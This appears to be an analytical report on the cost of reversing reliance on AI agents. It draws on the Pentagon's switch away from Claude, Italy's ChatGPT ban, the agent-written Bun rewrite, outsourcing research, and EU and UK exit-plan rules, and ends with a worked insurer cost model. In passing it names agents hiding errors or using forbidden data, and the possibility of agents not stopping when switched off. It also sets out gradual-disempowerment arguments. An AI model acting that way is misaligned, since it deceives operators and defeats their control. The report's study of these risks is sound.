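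Some people resisted replacing Claude because they thought the dispute might be settled. A technologist at the department said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build new workflows. The chief information officer of a federal agency planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle within six months. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to a rival and removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back.

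A firm reasons the same way when it puts off leaving an expensive supplier because the price may fall. If the government had settled with Anthropic in May, anyone who had rebuilt a system by April would have wasted the work. There was also a real chance of a reversal, since Anthropic had sued on 9 March. The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation but heard the case in May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court ruled two to one for the department on 25 September, ten days before the official said that use had ended. The timing may be a coincidence, because the department had already been planning for months to finish in September.

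Contractors were also unsure at first how much they had to remove. Hegseth's original announcement, quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), barred them from any commercial activity with Anthropic. A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the formal notice applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects.

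The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin said it did not depend on any single supplier of language models and predicted "minimal impacts", according to O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. Smaller firms began switching within days. An investor told CNBC that ten defence companies in his portfolio had stopped relying on Claude for defence work and were replacing it, as Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports. They were still replacing it when he spoke, so his account doesn't show how long the switch took.

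### The position in September

On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. His fullest account of the change is in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael did not explain whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. If the figure is roughly right, the department spent 195 days on the first nine tenths and at most another 25 on the last. At an even pace the last tenth would have taken 22 days, so there is no sign that a few very difficult systems delayed the move.

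Michael also said that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources said that Claude was still part of Maven more than a month after the August limit. The accounts could both be partly true if Palantir switched the main tasks to other models early and left Claude in place for others. One of them may also be wrong. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to present the move as a success, while most of the BBC's sources were anonymous and some no longer worked at the department.

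According to Michael, Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. This contradicts the complaints from the spring, but the models had changed since then. A department that takes seven months to replace a model may end up comparing an old version of that model with a new version of its replacement. Testing both on the same tasks would give better evidence than Michael's remarks.

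How an organisation lets its staff use a model can also matter more than which model it chooses. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home could equal four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on the department's own AI platform, which did not let staff build agents or connect the AI to their email.

Michael conceded that depending on a single model was a mistake, and would have been even without the dispute, because another company's model might have overtaken it. The department now plans to use several models, so removing the next supplier should take less time if each important system has already been tested with a second model.

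### How long such a switch takes at least

The department had several advantages. The order came from the president, three large companies wanted to take over the work, and Claude kept running during the move. It also had problems that another organisation might avoid, including a war, a court case that could have reversed the order, and staff who were in no hurry. A bank or hospital group whose staff supported the change might therefore take less than seven months.

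Still, a large organisation that needs security approval for each new model, and has only one approved, would be unwise to plan for less than half a year. By day 101 the department had not finished testing the replacements, which it would have had to do even if everyone had cooperated. An organisation with a second model already approved could skip much of that testing.

The department has not published the total cost of the switch. Saunders called it substantial and said the department would also lose productivity. Anthropic's contract, announced in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million, and Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion, but neither figure measures the cost of switching.

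Returning the same work to people would have taken longer wherever the department lacked trained analysts, because it would have had to recruit them and get them security clearances. NAV took about four and a half years to take over its software, even with its suppliers' help. The gap of nearly four years between the two organisations is only a rough indication of how much harder it is to rebuild a staff than to replace a model, because their work was so different.

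### Losing access without notice

Claude was available throughout the Pentagon's move, which gave the department a form of parallel running. But in an opinion quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, one of the judges who upheld the designation, accepted Hegseth's concern that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

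Italy suddenly lost access to ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, when the country's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy and OpenAI blocked the service there. The block lasted about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examined the effect on programmers by comparing their hourly output in Italy and other European countries. The study covered more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

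Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered, so each programmer lost the equivalent of about one day's work. Many people in Italy got round the ban. Use of the Tor network, which hides a user's location, and Google searches for tools that bypass blocks both increased. Many of the programmers may have been using ChatGPT again by the third day, so the recovery doesn't show that they had learned to work without it.

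A drop this large is hard to believe. ChatGPT was only four months old, and many of the programmers had probably not used it for work. If half of them had, every one of those users would have had to stop producing code to cut the total by 50%. Some may have spent the two days looking for a way round the ban, but that is unlikely to explain such a large effect.

In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky later studied the same ban using data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. They found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The early figure of 50% is therefore a poor guide to what a company would lose today. Programmers in 2023 mostly asked a chatbot for help and wrote the code themselves, whereas a company whose agents do the whole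 job could lose all its output at once.

Outages also show how much people rely on AI. Cheng, Lin and Zhao, in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that trading in American shares fell while ChatGPT was out of service, and fell most for companies that had just published news. Investors had apparently been using it to interpret the news. They could wait a few hours for it to return, so the study does not show how they would have coped with losing it permanently.

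Suppliers can also withdraw a model from a business customer. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Anthropic models, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, which makes an AI programming tool. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. It looked for capacity at other companies that hosted the same models, offered a discount on a Google model and let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts. Windsurf could offer these alternatives quickly because its product already worked with several models.

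An insurer whose agents stopped without warning could not work around the problem as easily as an Italian programmer did. Suppose it receives 400 claims a day and has kept ten adjusters, who can each settle ten a day. The backlog would grow by 300 claims a day. A two-day outage would leave 600 claims waiting, which the agents could probably clear soon after they came back. If the supplier had gone for good, the insurer would have to approve and connect another model. If that took as long as it did for the Pentagon, about 150 working days, the backlog would reach about 45,000 claims.

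## How far the outsourcing record applies to AI agents

When Bedfordshire County Council left its supplier, it took on hundreds of people who already did the work. An insurer with 45,000 unsettled claims and ten adjusters could not do the same if it were taking the work back from AI agents, because there would be no such staff to take on. But AI agents differ from outside suppliers in other ways that could make a return to people easier, so the outsourcing cases are only a partial guide.

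### Finding people to do the work

The government agency whose takeover failed had no help from its supplier's staff, and an insurer replacing AI agents would have no supplier staff to help it either. But the insurer could recruit adjusters from its competitors, whereas hardly anyone outside the agency knew its system. The lack of supplier staff therefore does the most harm where the work is specific to one organisation.

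Outsourcing also kept people learning the job. A claims firm has to train beginners to replace the adjusters who retire, so a client that wants the work back can look for staff there or at the firm's competitors. An industry that relies on AI agents can stop training people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that training can start to decline before agents can do the work, because once people expect AI to take over a task, employers have less reason to train anyone for it and students have less reason to learn it. The paper calls this anticipatory disinvestment.

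The evidence that AI reduces demand for workers is mixed. Klarna stopped recruiting for most jobs in 2023, but IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States. The official forecast is that the number of American claims adjusters will fall by only 5% over ten years.

Managers might also let training lapse without meaning to. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, suggests that AI output looks so much like finished work that managers think they no longer need the skill behind it, and hire fewer beginners. The paper draws on existing research rather than new data. Some of its most concrete evidence is a 2025 trial by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Experienced programmers working on their own large projects took 19% longer with AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the 19% figure is out of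 date, but people may still misjudge how much the tools help them. A manager who asks staff how much they depend on AI could get an equally inaccurate answer.

Another obstacle is that the amount of work may have grown. Outsourcing usually moved a job from one group of people to another. Agents can do far more of the same work for much less money, which lets an organisation expand. Suppose an insurer had 40 adjusters who settled 400 claims a day. With agents, it starts selling cheap cover for phones and bicycles, whose claims were never worth an adjuster's time, and the total rises to 2,000 claims a day. Returning all of that work to people would take 200 adjusters, five times the original number. The insurer would more likely stop covering phones and bicycles, so the reversal would also hurt customers.

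Organisations that backsourced mostly did so one at a time, for reasons such as a merger or a quarrel with the supplier. A few AI companies provide the models for many organisations, so a fault or a court ruling could affect all of them in the same week. Those taking work back would then compete for the same workers. If American insurers had replaced half of the country's 356,000 adjusters and wanted to reverse this, they would have to hire 178,000 people. The occupation has about 21,600 openings a year, so filling the jobs at that rate would take about eight years.

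Higher pay, shorter training and former adjusters willing to return would all speed this up. In the first year or two there might be plenty of former adjusters, because the insurers would have dismissed them at about the same time. Later there would be fewer, and an insurer could no longer hire experienced staff from competitors that had none. Nobody has observed a simultaneous reversal on this scale, so there is no good way to estimate how far wages would rise or how much work quality would fall.

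### Software that no employee has read

Taking a function back also means running its software, and agents increasingly write that software. NAV's suppliers knew its code better than NAV did, but their programmers could explain it to NAV's new staff. If agents wrote the code and no employee has read it, the organisation has nobody who can explain it.

A good example is Bun, a program for building and running JavaScript software that developers download more than 22 million times a month. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. The agents took 11 days to rewrite the 535,496 lines of code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team would have needed a year, with no time to fix faults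 or add features.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and had it write the rules down. He tried them on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. Within minutes the agents were undoing each other's work, so he changed their instructions and split them into four groups of 16. One agent translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and another made the corrections. The two reviewers saw only the new code, without the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

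The translation also depended on Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks. Sumner's team had written them in a third language, so the same tests worked on both the old and new versions. According to a Russian news report, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), the new version passed all of them on six platforms before Sumner adopted it. The tests missed 19 things that had worked before and no longer did, which the developers later found and say they have fixed. About 4% of the code is in sections where Rust does not fully check for memory errors.

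The work cost about 165,000 dollars at Anthropic's prices. That figure doesn't seem to include the computers that ran the tests, according to *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026). The 11 days also leave out most of the time before ordinary users got the result. Anthropic put the new version into Claude Code, its programming tool, on 17 June, and Willison (2026) found it in his copy. The first stable release for everyone else came on 20 August, 109 days after work began. That release also contained many new features and fixed over 2,900 issues (Bun, 2026), so the translation was not the only reason for the wait.

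Sumner had asked for an almost literal translation, partly so that his team could still maintain the code. Since then, agents have made most of the changes. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen counted 15,800 changes in one month from Bun's main bot account and 790 from Sumner. Sumner says most proposed changes now come from "Claude prompting Claude". Lockwood counted 1,277 of the bot's proposals waiting for a decision on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. In August, Piirainen found more than 5,000 undecided proposals from all contributors.

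Piirainen is a disappointed user, and a long queue does not prove that the team no longer understands its own program. People write confusing code too. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, said Bun's code was already full of "hacks on top of hacks" when Sumner wrote it by hand. But if the agents stopped tomorrow, Bun's developers would have to maintain months of changes they did not write and could hardly have had time to read.

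### What agents make easier

Bun is also the best evidence that agents can make part of a reversal easier. Sumner writes that until very recently the choice of programming language was a "one-way decision" for a project like this. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted in Willison (2026), said that programming languages used to create lock-in and that Bun could now move to almost any other language in a week or two. An insurer whose agents had built its claims software could have other agents document that software, then rebuild it with screens and forms that human adjusters can use.

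Using agents to rebuild a function works best where a computer can check the result. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks of this kind and its performance on open-ended ones. Translating a program that comes with a million checks is an unusually good fit. An insurer could similarly test whether its new software calculates the same payments as the old, provided that somebody knows the old payments were right. It has no such test for whether a new adjuster can negotiate with a claimant's lawyer. Agents can therefore cut the cost of rebuilding a department's systems by much more than the cost of rebuilding its staff.

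Agents can also log what they do, and an insurer that owns the logs can read them without anyone's cooperation. Some outsourcing suppliers, by contrast, moved their best people to other clients or charged heavily for their help. Logs can be detailed enough that, in Bun's case, Sumner can trace individual corrections to the reviewing agent that found the mistake. But a log of 100,000 claims shows only what the agents decided, and a beginner also has to learn which of those decisions were poor.

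Parallel running is also cheaper with agents. By Banerjee and Singh's illustrative figures, keeping the AI system for an extra year while a new analyst learns the job would add about 12% to the analyst's cost. An insurer could let its agents settle most claims while new adjusters practised on a few, and compare the results. Most of the expense would be the adjusters' pay, and the plan works only if the insurer can keep using its agents.

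An organisation can also switch models without moving any staff, as the Pentagon did. But easy switching could weaken its ability to work without AI, because an insurer with three approved models, for example, has less reason to pay for adjusters as a precaution.

### Different reasons for leaving

So far, companies have mostly reversed their use of AI because it did the work badly or did less of it than they expected. Klarna's chief executive complained about quality, and McDonald's drive-through system got orders wrong. Stronger models make these problems rarer, so going back is worthwhile for fewer organisations.

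Even if agents perform better, an organisation may have to stop using them for other reasons. They may have a security flaw that lets outsiders control them. A government may forbid their use, or the supplier may go bankrupt. The agents may also misbehave, for example by hiding errors or using data they aren't allowed to see. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner did much of the Bun translation with an early version of Claude Fable, a model that US export controls made unavailable for a time. An organisation that has to stop using its agents for one of these reasons still needs the work done, and often cannot choose the date.

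| Reason for leaving | Can the agents run during the handover? | Would another model solve the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor results | Yes | Often |
| Higher price | Yes | Often |
| Supplier withdraws the model | Not for long | Yes |
| Legal order against one supplier | If the order allows time | Yes |
| Security flaw or misbehaviour | Only under close supervision | If it does not share the fault |
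| Ban on AI for this kind of work | If the law allows time | No |

In most of these situations, switching to another model would be enough. People would have to take over only if no acceptable model were left, which should be uncommon but much harder to handle. By then the agents might have done the work well for years, and the organisation would have had little reason to keep anyone who could replace them. The companies that have reversed course so far did so early, while they could still find people who knew the work, so later reversals will probably be harder. This assumes that agents stop when their operators switch them off.

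*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a perfectly reliable AI system damages human skill the most, because people never have to work without it. That fits the accounting firm whose staff lost their skills while its software worked well. In the model, a society that had delegated an ability for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it. Such a slow recovery is hard to believe for most work, since Lockheed took only about five years to get from its first L-1011 to its most efficiently built one. Recovery could take centuries only if nobody anywhere could still do the job and no useful records had survived.

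### When a whole society cannot go back

Kulveit and colleagues consider what could happen if organisations everywhere kept handing over functions to AI. They fear that people would become disempowered, no longer able to command resources or influence events to any real extent. Companies, governments and individuals would each delegate work because it benefits them, and the combined result would become practically irreversible, even if no AI system seized power.

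1. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. A state that relies on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has to keep them reasonably content.
2. Competition punishes anyone who holds back. A company that keeps close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a country that limits AI falls behind its rivals.
3. Human skills decline, because people stop investing in abilities that they expect AI to replace.
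4. People lose the means to demand a change. Workers whom nobody needs cannot put pressure on an employer by striking, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. Some states that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens in this way.
5. Attempts to repair one part of society weaken another. If the state supports people who have lost their income to AI, they come to depend on the state, which gains power over them. Meanwhile AI companies can spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion.
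6. The harm is hard to recognise, since the economy can grow while people lose influence over it. When they do notice, they may no longer be able to recover.

Research on outsourcing bears mainly on the third step, the loss of skill. The second step raises the yearly cost of working without AI, so a company might be unable to afford human staff even if switching back cost nothing. The fourth and fifth steps are about who has the power to order a reversal. NAV's managers had that power throughout, as did managers in nearly every other outsourcing case. The cost of reversal for individual organisations therefore doesn't settle whether Kulveit and colleagues are right.

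*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can have the legal right and the technical means to stop an AI system but find it very hard to use them because it has no workable alternative. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human ability would cost more than institutions could reasonably pay. The threshold describes lock-in across a whole society, and the paper does not specify where it lies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent agents. If so, employment could hold up for some time while workers decided less and less for themselves.

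### How quickly organisations change

Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to transform society, but they think the speed will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but testing them on patients takes years. They see existing institutions as stabilising but in need of serious reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. On this view, organisations will hand over their functions gradually enough for governments to notice problems and respond.

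Slow adoption of AI agents is less reassuring if an organisation later wants to take the work back, because the same obstacles slow that too. Allianz built Project Nemo in under 100 days, whereas NAV needed about four and a half years to take back its software. The two projects are too different for a precise comparison, but an organisation can stop using a skill much faster than it can rebuild one. Gradual adoption helps only if organisations use the extra time to keep their people in practice or prepare another way of doing the work.

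*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, likens AI to electricity and the internet. That comparison suggests another objection to the disempowerment argument. No modern city could give up electricity, but its residents can still vote out their government, so depending on a technology does not in itself take away people's power. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that earlier technologies automated narrow tasks and left decisions to people, whereas AI could replace human thinking almost everywhere. The disagreement is then more about whether people will keep making the important decisions than whether they could manage without the technology.

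Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. Their account has little room for conflict or organised resistance, which have often changed the course of earlier technologies. Jedlička does not claim that resistance always succeeds, and counts lock-in among the forces that will shape the outcome. In Hila's model, too, the direction can change, because people may stop delegating to AI once its mistakes have destroyed their trust. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect those who resist to lose out eventually to those who don't.

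Resistance has had some success so far. A union helped save 45 jobs at the Commonwealth Bank. The US government forced a leading AI company out of its defence systems although many users wanted to keep the model, and an appeals court upheld the decision. The government therefore still had some control over its AI suppliers. But the Pentagon then gave most of the work to other companies' models, so the episode doesn't show that a government could do without AI.

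The evidence on speed mostly supports Kapoor and colleagues. Only a fifth of the customer service leaders in Gartner's survey had cut staff because of AI, and the Pentagon took seven months to change models under a direct order. Even at Bun, where agents did the translation in 11 days, most users waited until August for a stable release. It is still unknown whether companies that go back to people will lose customers to rivals that keep their agents. Researchers would have to follow such companies to find out.

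Organisations have used AI agents for only a few years, too short a time to test a prediction about gradual change across a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major business decisions that AI systems make, and how much money these systems spend without supervision. These figures would measure how much organisations had handed over, but not whether they could take it back. For example, a bank whose agents approve every loan might or might not still employ loan officers who could resume the work.

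## What it costs to keep reversal possible

A bank whose agents approve every loan can preserve its ability to lend without them, but it has to prepare while the agents are still running. Most of the precautions are borrowed from outsourcing, and their prices vary widely. The cheapest mainly protect an organisation against losing its supplier. An organisation that wants to be able to return the work to people needs staff, who cost much more.

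### Exit clauses and handover duties

An exit clause sets out in advance how a client can leave, how much notice each side must give, what the client pays and what help the supplier must provide during the handover. NAV could adapt terms already in its contracts, but the company with 150,000 employees had to negotiate exit terms with a supplier it had fallen out with.

Von Bary and Westner cite research by Veltri and colleagues which found that taking work back is easier if the contract sets out the steps for early termination. But the evidence is thin, because only two of the 31 publications Von Bary and Westner reviewed discuss planning for a reversal from the start. One relies on interviews about a single case and the other on press reports.

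Drafting an exit clause costs little, but the supplier may charge for it. In IT World Canada's *Ask these 9 questions before insourcing outsourced IT*, the consultant Adam Strichman explains that outsourcing suppliers make early exits expensive because they often spend millions taking over a client's systems. An AI provider that sells the same model to thousands of customers spends far less on each one, so it has less reason to demand a large exit fee.

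The most useful contract terms for AI agents are probably a long notice period before the provider withdraws a model (Windsurf had less than five days' notice), a fixed price during the handover, and copies of the logs and instructions. These terms can't help much if the provider goes bankrupt or a government bans the model, and the organisation would still need trained adjusters.

Some outsourcing contracts use escrow, in which a third party holds material such as a copy of the software for the client to use if the supplier fails. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, mentions escrow as a temporary measure in its *Outsourcing and third party risk management*. A leading AI company is unlikely to deposit its best model with a third party. But an insurer that uses an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can keep its own copy.

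### Documentation

Documents help more with work like handling the bank's savings accounts than with spotting a forged cheque. The best time to record what experienced people know is before they leave, and recording it takes some of their working time.

AI agents make documentation cheaper, because they can write procedures and keep them up to date. The instructions an insurer gives its agents also describe how it currently wants claims handled. However, people wrote them for a model already trained on insurance material, so they may leave out things a beginner needs. The insurer can check by asking somebody who has never handled a claim to settle 20 old ones using only the documents. An experienced adjuster then has to mark the results, so documentation works best alongside retained staff.

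### A second supplier

An organisation can keep a second model approved, connected to its systems and tested on its own work. Windsurf already worked with several models and could offer alternatives quickly, whereas the Pentagon needed about seven months.

Keeping a second supplier's model ready mainly means testing every change twice and maintaining two sets of instructions. It makes sense to give the second model a small share of real claims all the time, perhaps a tenth, because a model that has only passed a test may fail on unusual cases. The two suppliers may still depend on the same data centres, or their models may share a security flaw. A second model also doesn't keep staff in practice at handling claims themselves.

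### Handing over in stages

Handing work over in stages lets an organisation find problems while the people who know the job are still there, as they were when the Commonwealth Bank reversed its job cuts. It also delays the savings. If replacing staff with agents would save 1.96 million dollars a year, keeping half the staff for another six months costs about 490,000 dollars. The protection lasts only as long as the staff stay, so it helps if the agents disappoint early but is of little use if a ban comes five years later. An organisation could instead skip the last stage and permanently leave a tenth of the work with people, which would keep them in practice.

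### Retained staff

Organisations that took work back smoothly tended to have people who already knew how to do it, but the cases don't show how much difference each retained person made. The organisation has to pay retained staff in full every year, but it needs some of them anyway to check the agents' work, answer complaints and handle cases that agents can't. Only the pay of staff beyond that number is a cost of keeping reversal possible. The organisation also has to give retained staff a reason to stay, which NAV failed to do for many of its advisers, and enough practice to keep their skills, which the accounting firm's staff lost.

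### Regular practice without the system

Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades, because automation does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still control the aircraft and read its instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and noticing instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

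In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand and found more loss of basic control skills. Long-haul pilots, who land much less often, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Neither study randomly assigned pilots to practise more or less, so some of the difference between pilots may have other causes. Still, both suggest that practice time is best spent on whatever the automation normally does.

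American rules require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days, and some of these can be in a simulator. A similar interval may suit other work, since the ambulance records show that paramedics who stayed with a company lost about 23% of their experience each quarter.

An insurer could do something similar by giving each retained adjuster a random sample of claims to settle before seeing the agent's decisions. The sample would include some difficult claims, and comparing the two sets of decisions would also reveal some of the agent's mistakes. If the agent is usually better, the insurer can let it review the adjuster's decision before the customer hears the outcome. The practice then takes up the adjuster's time but does not make the service worse.

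### What financial regulators require

Banks and insurers in the EU already have to plan how they would leave important suppliers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a financial firm that buys computing services for a critical or important function must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking the rules or harming its clients. It needs a written exit plan that is "sufficiently tested" and periodically reviewed. It must also identify alternatives and work out how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house.

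DORA also requires that the firm be able to end the contract if, for example, the supplier seriously breaks the law or has weak security. The supplier must return data in an accessible format and, for critical or important functions, keep the service running during an adequate transition period. Before signing, the firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. As a last resort, regulators can order firms to stop using a supplier that the EU has designated as critical, but must give them time to carry out their exit plans.

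The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) sets more detailed rules, requiring a firm to have a separate exit plan for each contract covering a critical or important function. Each plan must be realistic and account for long interruptions, poor service and unexpected termination. The firm must also keep enough skill to oversee its suppliers, which is a lower standard than being able to do their work. For example, an adjuster might be able to read an agent's performance reports but not settle a difficult claim.

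Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects a firm to maintain and test an exit plan for each material outsourcing arrangement. The plan must cover a planned departure and a "stressed exit", such as one caused by the supplier's insolvency. Firms should start planning before they outsource, and estimate the cost, staff and time that leaving would take. The PRA's priority is that important services continue, and it lets firms choose whether to switch suppliers, bring the work in-house or use any other workable method.

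EU and British regulators want firms to test their exit plans as well as write them. But DORA's exit provisions don't set a fixed interval for the tests or require a full rehearsal, and the PRA expects firms to test their plans for stressed exits only "as far as possible". A firm might restore its data, move some cases to another model and record a successful test. That could be a good test of switching models, but it wouldn't show whether the firm's employees could do the work themselves.

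These duties also depend on having a supplier. An insurer that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would have no AI provider to leave, so it might not need an exit plan for the model itself. It would still have to plan for technical failures, and its adjusters would lose their skills just as quickly.

Some insurers have planned for staffing in more detail. In 2019 the Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed their plans for the failure of companies that administered their policies. Good plans considered how many extra employees the insurer would need, where they would work and how long the change would take. Some contracts provided for the supplier's employees to transfer to the insurer under the TUPE regulations, but this wouldn't help if the supplier's work was done by AI agents. Some insurers also planned to act jointly with others that used the same supplier, but they would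 be competing for adjusters if they all had to replace the same agents.

### Guidance on AI

In December 2025, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, issued guidance on how to apply DORA, which is binding, to AI systems. The guidance is aimed particularly at banks and at insurers under the EU's Solvency II rules (Regulation Tomorrow, *BaFin issues guidance on ICT risks associated with the use of AI*). It is non-binding and places AI within firms' existing procedures for managing technology and suppliers (Jones Day, *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI*, 2026).

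BaFin also wants firms to assess lock-in and make sure they can move models and training data, according to QA Financial's *Europe's AI testing rules tighten as BaFin frames GenAI as resilience risk*. This should make it easier to switch models, but it would help firms return work to people only if staff could learn something from the data.

The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for AI in November 2026. The title of the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is the US government's new name for AI, so the framework covers ordinary AI systems too. One of its six pillars is resilience, which the OCC (2026) describes as a bank's ability to recover from a failed system or agent "while continuing critical business processes". This is closer to the problem of returning work to people than a rule about moving data would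 be. The OCC also suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm. But the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), so it doesn't oblige a bank to test an exit.

Many banks may be unprepared even to stop an AI system quickly. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) describes a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks. A bank without a quick way to stop an AI system is unlikely to have rehearsed working without it. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites sources who said the Bank of England and the European Central Bank want banks to improve their recovery plans because of advances in AI.

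### A worked estimate

How much an organisation should spend on these precautions depends on what a reversal would cost. Suppose an insurer replaces most of its 40 adjusters with AI agents. The figures in this example are invented and chosen to be simple.

| Item | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Original department | 40 posts at $80,000 | $3.20 million a year |
| AI agents | All running costs | $0.60 million a year |
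| Retained staff | 8 posts at $80,000 | $0.64 million a year |
| **Saving from using agents** | | **$1.96 million a year** |
| Recruitment | 32 posts at 20% of salary | $0.51 million, once |
| Training | 32 people at half output for six months | $0.64 million, once |
| Parallel running | Agents for six months | $0.30 million, once |
| **Cost of a planned return to people** | | **$1.45 million, once** |

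A planned return of the work to human adjusters costs the insurer about as much as it saves in nine months by using agents. Over a three-year planning period, the return would be worthwhile only if the agents' failures cost at least about 2.4 million dollars a year more than the adjusters' mistakes. That figure is the yearly saving plus a third of the reversal cost.

An AI provider's bill is a poor guide to the cost of hiring people because, unlike an outsourcing bill, it doesn't include the wages of the supplier's staff. Applying rules of thumb from outsourcing to it would therefore give a much lower reversal cost than the estimate here. A consultant quoted by IT World Canada suggests budgeting 15% to 25% of the monthly outsourcing bill for each month of a complex transition, which takes nine to 16 months. That adds up to at most four months' fees, which for the agents is 200,000 dollars,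 about a seventh of the estimate.

The result is most sensitive to training time. Some of NAV's interviewees said new people needed up to two years to become fully productive. If the new adjusters worked at half output for that long, with the agents running alongside them, the cost would rise to $4.27 million, equal to about 26 months of savings.

Keeping 16 adjusters instead of eight would do little to reduce the cost of a planned return. The extra eight would cost 640,000 dollars a year and save a one-time 290,000 dollars in recruitment and training. They are worth keeping only if they would shorten an interruption of service.

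### If the agents stop suddenly

Suppose the agents stop without warning and the insurer can't use another model. Hiring 32 adjusters takes three months, and they then work at half output for six months. A complete stop would cost the insurer 2 million dollars a month in penalties, lost customers and extra work, and a partial stop would cost proportionately less.

With eight retained adjusters, four-fifths of the work goes undone for three months and two-fifths for the next six. This is equivalent to stopping all work for 4.8 months and costs 9.6 million dollars. Recruitment and training bring the total to about 10.75 million, or five and a half years' savings. A sudden return therefore costs more than seven times as much as a planned one, almost entirely because of the work left undone.

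With 16 retained adjusters, the damage equals that of a complete stop lasting 3.6 months. The insurer saves about 2.69 million dollars, of which 2.4 million comes from the shorter interruption and 290,000 from recruitment and training. The extra adjusters cost 640,000 dollars a year, so keeping them saves money on average if the yearly chance of such an event is above 24%, or about once every four years.

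That probability changes a lot with the cost of a stop, the speed of hiring and the skill of the people who stayed. In the Careerminds survey, most employers that rehired did so within six months, so six months is a reasonable figure for slower hiring. For skill loss, the ambulance study implies that people who stay but don't practise keep 35% of their experience after a year. At the rate Lockheed's workers learned, somebody with 35% of their earlier experience would work at about half speed. This estimate combines results from two very different industries, so it is only rough.

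| Situation | Yearly chance at which eight more people pay, if a complete stop costs $2 million a month | The same, at $10 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| Three months to hire, six months to train | 24% | 5% |
| Six months to hire, six months to train | 16% | 4% |
| Six months to hire, two years to train | 8% | 2% |
| As in the first row, but retained staff have not practised for a year and need six months to recover | 48% | 10% |
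| As in the first row, but each experienced person can teach only two newcomers at a time | 9% | 2% |

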